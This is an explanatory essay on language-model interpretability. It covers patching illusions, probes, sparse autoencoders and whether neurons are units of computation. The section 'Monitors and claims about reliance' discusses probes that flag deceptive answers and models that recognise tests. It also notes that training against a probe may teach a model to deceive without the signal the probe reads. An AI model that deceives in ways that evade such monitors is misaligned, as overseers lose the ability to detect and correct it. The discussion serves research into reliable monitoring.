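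Patching may still create an unnatural combination of activations, although it looks safer because the replacement comes from a real run. Researchers disagree about patching along one or a few directions instead of replacing a whole activation. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023), Makelov, Lange and Nanda argue that this can produce an effect through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

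Suppose a layer has two activations, h₁ and h₂. The first tracks the property of interest, with a value of +1 or −1, but later layers don't use it. The second is always 0, though changing it would affect later layers. A researcher patches the direction v = (1, 1)/√2 from a run in which the property is +1 into a run in which it is −1.

| | h₁ | h₂ | What later layers receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | −1 | 0 | 0 |
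| Source run | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Original run, patched along v | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Original run, both values replaced | +1 | 0 | 0 |

The source run lies at 1/√2 along v and the original run at −1/√2, so the patch moves the original run by √2 along v, which adds 1 to each activation. Later layers then respond as if they had received information about the property. The researcher would conclude that v carries the property to the output, although replacing the whole layer has no effect and h₂ never equals 1 in a normal run. This resembles the earlier example in which a current applied to r₂ controlled an animal's choice.

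Makelov and colleagues found such cases in GPT-2's name completion and in the recall of facts. In a reply published in 2024, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argue that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because sensible explanations also meet it. They attribute the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. The two sides disagree about how common the problem is, but the example above shows that it is possible. The example also suggests replacing the whole activation as a check. If the full replacement has no effect but a patch along one direction has a large effect, the patch has probably activated a pathway that is normally inactive. If both have an effect, the result is more credible. The check is imperfect, because backups elsewhere in the model can also hide the effect of a full replacement.

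### Brains and models as objects of experiment

Language models avoid several problems that neuroscientists face. A researcher with access to a model can record every activation for every token instead of extrapolating from a sample. The same input gives the same activations each time, apart from tiny rounding differences, so the researcher does not need to average over repeats or ask whether noise correlations limit the information a population carries. Activations still vary between inputs, and this variation takes the place of noise in Sadeghi and Becker's formula.

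Researchers can't use choice probability to study a language model's response to a single prompt, because the measure relies on a neuron's activity varying while the stimulus stays the same. If they run one prompt many times, the activations that produce the first word don't vary at all. The word may vary, because the software picks it at random from the model's probabilities, but the pick happens after the activations are computed and can't be predicted from them. Every activation at that point therefore has a choice probability of exactly 0.5, even if it helps determine the model's probabilities. Researchers have to vary the prompt instead, which brings back the problem of properties that vary together.

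Because a language model's weights are known, researchers can make measurements that have no equivalent in a brain. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) calculated how sensitive a model's prediction error is to small changes along the directions that a probe uses. They followed 12 linguistic properties through the training of two Pythia models. Decodability usually rose and stayed high. Sensitivity peaked early and then fell for parts of speech and some other properties, and for several properties it rose again later. It first peaked before decodability rose most steeply for 9 of the 12 properties in the larger model and 11 in the smaller one. A probe's steady score therefore hid large changes in how much the directions mattered to the model's predictions. However, sensitivity covers only small changes, so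 it could miss a property whose removal would make the predictions much worse.

Researchers can make exact changes to a model and undo them completely, so they can compare its responses to the same prompt with and without a change as often as needed. Fakhar and colleagues' method of silencing units in many combinations is practical in a small model and possible in a larger one by sampling the combinations.

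The direction of causation is also easier to establish. In a standard transformer, later layers can't influence earlier ones while the model is computing a word, so an early activation can't result from a later decision about the same word. Brette's objection that causation in the brain is circular therefore applies less here. But the word then becomes part of the input, and any decision it expresses can affect every layer as the model computes later words. Over a long response, this creates a feedback loop like the one between an animal's movements and what it sees. Looped models, which pass activations through the same layers several times, also have feedback before they produce a word.

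None of these advantages removes the difficulty that Devbunova found. A question's layout and purpose vary together in the data, so even complete recordings can't separate them. Gessell and colleagues' thought experiment about the dead neuroscientist's labels would also still apply if a model were measured perfectly. But researchers can write as many new prompts as they need, so such confounds are easier to remove than in an experiment with monkeys.

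### Monitors and claims about reliance

A developer might use a probe to flag deceptive answers for review. This requires what Weiskopf calls a predictive inference, not a functional one. If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, and the probe flags 90% of deceptive answers and 1% of honest ones, about 8% of the flagged answers will be deceptive. This figure doesn't depend on whether the model uses the direction that the probe reads. The probe could read a side effect of deception and work just as well, as long as the side effect continued to accompany deception.

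A monitor therefore has to predict well under the conditions in which it will be used. One test is to compare it with signals that take less computation. Sadeghi and Becker's probe for unanswerable questions was no better than the model's uncertainty about its first word at separating hesitant errors from confident ones. They also showed that a probe can help decide which questions to steer, even if its own direction is not a good one to steer along. Steering all questions along the mean difference towards "unknown" raised the share of hesitant errors on which Qwen abstained by 30 percentage points, but Qwen also lost 3 points of its correct answers. When they steered only the questions that the probe flagged, Qwen kept 84% of the gain and lost 0.8 points. In Gemma, steering only the flagged questions prevented very little of the loss.

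A model can recognise a test without acting on that recognition. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work in which models that mentioned being tested behaved much as they otherwise would have. To support the claim that a model behaved well *because* it recognised a test, a researcher would have to change the model's internal signal for being tested, keep the prompt the same, and find that the behaviour changed in the predicted direction. This intervention would have to affect the behaviour more than interventions on random directions or directions for related concepts, and the model would have to keep writing coherent text.

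Monitoring can also require this stronger evidence. If developers train a model until the probe stops flagging it, the model may learn to deceive without the side effect that the probe was reading, however accurate the probe was before. Training would have a harder time removing a signal that the model needs in order to deceive, but it might still move that signal to directions that the probe doesn't read.

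## Whether sparse features are the units a language model computes with

A probe can find only a property that a researcher has chosen to look for. A sparse autoencoder instead learns, without labels, to rebuild a language model's activations from a few active features of a large dictionary, and researchers work out afterwards what each feature stands for. Many hoped that these features would be the units the model computes with. Barez and colleagues trace the method directly to sparse coding, including Olshausen and Field's model of natural images. So, as with sparse coding, the question is whether later stages use an efficient description in the form in which researchers find it.

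### From image patches to activations

For a list of activations x, a standard sparse autoencoder calculates

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of f is the activity of one feature, the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction, and the b terms are constant offsets. Training looks for the values that minimise the average of

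L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

over a very large number of tokens. This is Olshausen and Field's cost with |a| as the penalty, except that activities can't be negative. As in their model, the dictionary's elements can't simply grow to lower the penalty, because the columns of W_dec keep a length of 1. Some later designs replace the penalty with a rule that keeps only the largest activities, or give each feature its own threshold.

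Olshausen and Field's method was applied to patches of photographs, while sparse autoencoders are applied to a language model's activations. The two methods also find the activities differently. In Olshausen and Field's, the elements compete over many steps until their activities settle. An autoencoder's encoder computes them in a single pass, which is fast enough for billions of tokens but less capable.

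A single-pass encoder can't always find the description with the lowest loss. The earlier two-pixel dictionary has one element for the left pixel, one for the right and one for the pair. If λ is 1, the lowest-loss description of the image (3, 0) uses only the left element, that of (0, 3) only the right, and that of (1.5, 1.5) only the pair. The encoder computes the pair's activity as a weighted sum plus an offset, and sets negative results to zero. Because (1.5, 1.5) is halfway between the other two images, its result before that last step is the average of theirs. If the pair is inactive for (3, 0) and (0, 3), it must therefore also be inactive for (1.5, 1.5).

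### Features in language models, 2022 to 2024

Researchers wanted a dictionary larger than the number of neurons because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. Anthropic (2022) explored an explanation called superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Suppose three features share two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first is active with a value of 1, the measurement along its direction is 1, and the measurements along the other two are −0.5, which a threshold at zero removes. If the first two are both active with a value of 1, the measurement along each of their directions is only 0.5. The arrangement therefore works well when features are rarely active together.

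If superposition is common, single neurons are the wrong units to study, and a sparse dictionary might recover the underlying features. Anthropic (2023) tried this on a one-layer transformer and found features that were much easier to understand than its neurons. Anthropic (2024) then extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Some responded to the same idea in several languages and in pictures. When the researchers greatly increased the activity of a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge.

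These results were good evidence that the features belonged to the model. People could interpret the features, nobody had supplied the labels, and changing a feature changed the output in a way that matched its apparent meaning. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) also mentions some practical successes. Marks and colleagues used features to find and remove bias in a classifier, and Smith and Brinkmann used them to find misaligned ones in a model of human preferences. But each study examined a single example, and the studies varied in how carefully they compared the features with simpler methods.

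### Comparisons with plain probes

If the features match concepts that the model uses, a probe built on a few of them should need less data and be more robust than one trained on raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline came from a front page. They ran the activations of Gemma-2-9B through autoencoders with 16,000 to a million features. For each task, they kept the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between "yes" and "no" examples, and trained a linear probe on them. The baselines were an ordinary linear probe and four other standard methods.

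The researchers measured what a practitioner would gain from having autoencoder probes as an extra option. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data, once with the autoencoder probes among the options and once without. If they had instead tried many autoencoders and reported the best test score, luck would have favoured the autoencoders. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the extra option slightly lowered the average test score. It also gave no average gain when they reduced the training set to as few as two examples or made one answer as rare as 5%. When they mislabelled up to half of the training examples, an autoencoder probe did no better than an ordinary one.

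Ordinary probes also generalised better than probes on sparse features when the test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", the eight features that best separated the training examples included one that responded to mentions of living rooms and another that responded to objects and materials from scientific experiments. Using only the feature that another language model judged most relevant raised the AUROC by 0.024. Removing less relevant features raised it by 0.052 on a second task, but a third task seemed to need all eight.

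Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind got a similar result on a more practical problem, detecting harmful requests. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, they tested probes on new kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect, and probes built on sparse features did worse. The team then made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

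*AxBench* (Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods of steering language models and detecting concepts in them. For steering, asking for a concept in the prompt worked better than any change to the activations, and sparse autoencoders weren't competitive. For detection, the simple difference between average activations was among the best methods.

These results count against sparse autoencoders as tools, but they are weaker evidence about whether features are units of computation. Sadeghi and Becker's experiments showed that the direction that best detects a property can be poor at changing the model's behaviour. A probe can therefore beat a feature at detection even if the model uses the feature and not the probe's direction. A prompt affects every layer, so its success at steering is weak evidence about the features in one layer.

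### How a sparse dictionary can divide a concept wrongly

Feature absorption, one of the faults the DeepMind researchers mention, bears more directly on the question. A feature that seems to have a clear meaning can fail to respond to many of the cases it should cover, because the autoencoder's penalty is lower when another feature handles them.

Suppose a model represents "animal" with a direction a and "dog" with a perpendicular direction d, both of length 1. Its activation is a + d for a dog and a alone for any other animal. A dictionary can describe a dog in two ways.

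| Dictionary | Activities for a dog | Penalty for a dog |
|---|---|---|
| a and d | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| a and (a + d)/√2 | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly, and a single-pass encoder can produce either set of activities. Training favors the second dictionary because its penalty is lower. The "animal" feature in that dictionary responds to cats and horses but not to dogs. If a researcher switched that feature off while the model processed text about a dog, nothing would change, even if later layers relied on the direction a to treat dogs as animals. The researcher might wrongly conclude that the model does not use the fact that a dog is an animal.

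### Random models and random dictionaries

The early case for sparse features as units of computation relied heavily on how easy they were to interpret. To test this evidence, researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing about language. These autoencoders can get scores similar to those of autoencoders trained on learned models, at least on the usual summary metrics. The text itself may consist of sparse features that a random network largely preserves, or the random network may create similar structure. Some features of trained models clearly come from learned computation, but a good average score doesn't show which ones.

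Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested four autoencoder designs on artificial data built from features they had chosen, so they knew which features the autoencoders should find. Three of the four designs accounted for about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. An autoencoder can evidently describe activations fairly well with a dictionary that is mostly wrong. On real activations, the researchers also trained autoencoders that had some parts fixed at random values, and these did nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests.

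This is stronger evidence against the original case than a probe's better performance, because it weakens the inference that a dictionary's features are the model's own units if they are readable. But artificial data may differ from a language model's activations in ways that matter, so the 7% to 9% is not an estimate of what share of the features in Claude or Gemma are real.

### What survives of the case for autoencoders

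A probe needs labelled examples, whereas an autoencoder can suggest a concept that nobody thought to label. Kantamneni and colleagues didn't test this advantage, because all their tasks came with labels, and they say they can't rule out other uses. But they also found that simple baselines could provide much of the insight into faulty datasets that the features had seemed to offer. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising results repeatedly disappeared once the researchers found a strong baseline. It adds that newer autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately without a matching improvement on probing tasks.

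Accurate reconstruction matters more to the claim that sparse features are the model's units. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimates that when a researcher replaces a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model usually predicts text no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The autoencoder evidently leaves out something important to the model's predictions. Neel Nanda replied that it is difficult to convert the drop in performance into computing power, and guessed that the features could be useful despite the errors. That is a reasonable defence of autoencoders as a tool, but a full account of the model's units would have to include what they leave out.

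Poor steering results may partly reflect the choice of features, since a feature can respond reliably to a concept in the input but have little effect on the output. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner report that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer behaviour. Researchers have also changed what the autoencoders describe, and a later Anthropic update presents some that work with averages over a whole turn of a conversation.

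Anthropic's interpretability team once aimed mainly to decompose models fully, but now gives priority to work that could help with safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Lindsey's reasons include models' unwanted behaviour and the difficulty of monitoring reasoning that they don't write down. These reasons concern urgency and don't settle whether a full decomposition is possible.

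### The return to single neurons

The neurons in this dispute are in a transformer's MLP layers, which process each token separately. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the current activations, passes it through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a fixed list of numbers, its output vector. The model adds the product to the residual stream, the running total of activations that every layer reads from and adds to.

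Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with these neurons as with autoencoder features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made a verb agree with its subject. In another task, the model had to get from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Small groups of neurons handled particular steps, and altering them could change the answer. This result removes one reason to prefer a learned dictionary, which, unlike neurons, requires extra training.

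In October 2026, Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that the field had misread its main evidence for superposition. Cammarata calls each sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, a pole. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In Anthropic's 2023 study, by contrast, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for how well a person could interpret it.

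Cammarata warns against taking the 90% too literally. The figure depends on how weak an activation must be before a researcher ignores it, and on what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron that responds to the Titanic also responds, more weakly, to other voyages and to steam engines. Counting each pole separately also makes neurons look simpler. If a neuron's two poles are independent, about 81% of neurons respond to one thing at each pole, and even then the two things may be unrelated.

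On this account, many of a neuron's apparently unrelated responses grew out of earlier ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and then also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. This explains how the neuron came to respond to all three, but later layers might still need to distinguish them.

Cammarata's reading of the best-known example is more relevant to whether a network uses a signal. In an image model, the signal for cars appeared to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. Researchers, including Cammarata, had assumed that the network was storing the car signal there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. A decoder might well have found the car signal in the dog neurons, even though the network did not use it.

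### Three measures of a neuron's job

Cammarata's estimate mainly concerns the texts that make a neuron respond, though the audits also cover the words that come next. Some of the Titanic neuron's supposedly unrelated responses came just before the word "boat". The automated tool had missed this because it used only earlier words.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working at Anthropic, judge a neuron by what it contributes to the output. They use the J-lens, which estimates how a small change at one layer affects the output on average across many contexts. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to identify the concepts a model is ready to put into words. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in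 at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

The two measures can give different results for the same neuron. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both in a passage about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron has two functions if we classify them by the subjects of the passages, but only one if we classify them by the word it promotes.

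But the output measure averages over contexts, which could hide differences in how later layers use a neuron's output. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, so its output is similar in every context, though later layers may use it differently in each. The average is also noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions in the text corrupt it, and they improved the lens by grouping similar activations and discarding the groups that gave poor readings. Besides using the lens, Shone and Dunlap switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers. They found that a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

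In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring use. They traced which earlier neurons drove a neuron in each context and how later neurons used its output, then grouped similar contexts into modes. Most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect.

| Study | What counts as one job | What the measure concerns |
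|---|---|---|
| Cammarata | A pole's stronger responses share a theme | Mainly what the neuron responds to |
| Shone and Dunlap | The neuron doesn't contribute two unrelated concepts at once | Its effect on the output |
| Tigges and colleagues | The neuron has similar causes and similar uses across contexts | Both what drives it and what later neurons take from it |

Tigges and colleagues also tested written descriptions of neurons. Given only a description, a language model could tell passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. In another test, the researchers disabled a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values a language model predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that replacing those activations could repair. The second result is more relevant to what the model uses, because the predicted values had to preserve whatever the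 rest of the model used from the neuron.

### Objections to the neuron account

Tigges and colleagues disabled the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied on each pass, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. The model sends each token to a few specialised groups of neurons called experts. It also has another group that is always active, which they did not include in the test. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) calculates that including this group raises the share of active neurons kept under the same rule from 7.8% to about 18%.

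The reply also measured how many neurons 23 models needed on each token to keep their error from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Each of those neurons could still have a single function, so the result doesn't contradict Cammarata's 90%. But explaining one token in terms of neurons may require hundreds of thousands of them. Shone and Dunlap found something similar with facts. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represented related concepts.

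The two sides may also be describing different parts of the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where there is more need for compression, but not in the neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. If that is right, finding no superposition in the neurons would not rule it out in the residual stream. Kantamneni and colleagues, like many researchers, trained their probes on the residual stream, which has no neurons of its own to use as units instead of sparse features.

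Neurons haven't consistently outperformed other methods on practical tasks either. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. At detecting harmful text, the neurons beat keyword searches but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Autoencoder features had also fallen short in a similar comparison. If that result doesn't prove that features aren't units of computation, the neurons' result doesn't prove that neurons aren't.

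### Evidence that would identify a unit

Steering a model with a feature is not enough to show that the model computes with it. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single direction that steered a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of directions that each steered towards one task but together steered towards an unrelated third. A researcher who had tried only one strength could have named the direction after one task and missed the others. As with patching, an unnatural activation may also trigger a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. The change therefore needs to stay within the range of activations that real text produces, and its effect should grow as the feature's description predicts.

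*J-Space* suggests three requirements for a claimed representation: a way to identify it, evidence that it has a causal role, and evidence that the model uses it in different contexts. A compact description could sometimes meet all three. In the dog example, adding (a + d)/√2 would make the model write about dogs in many contexts, even though it combines two directions that the model treats separately.

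The model's connections could expose the mistake. Suppose an activation is x = Σ fᵢdᵢ + e, where e is the part that the autoencoder fails to rebuild. A later neuron with input weights r receives

r·x = Σ fᵢ(r·dᵢ) + r·e

This total, like the total brightness of the two-pixel image, doesn't depend on the dictionary. But if some earlier neurons write only a and others only d, and some later neurons read only a and others only d, then a and d are better candidates for units than their mixture. A convincing feature would have its own writers and readers, and the leftover term r·e would make little difference to them. It should also reappear when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start, which Barez and colleagues list as a known difficulty. MLP neurons have an advantage as candidate units because the model's nonlinearity acts on each one separately, though later layers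 may still respond only to sums over many of them.

The unit might also be a position on a loop, rather than a neuron or a single direction. According to Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks*, models represent the days of the week as points on a loop. An autoencoder could assign one feature to each day, and all seven features might be readable and good for steering even if the model worked with the angle around the loop. If the loop is a circle with the days evenly spaced, the average of the points for Monday and Wednesday lies between the centre and Tuesday. A model that reads the angle should treat that average as a weak Tuesday, whereas a model that reads seven separate features should treat it as part Monday and part Wednesday. Ruff and colleagues found a similar contrast between the effects of stimulating MT and the prefrontal cortex.
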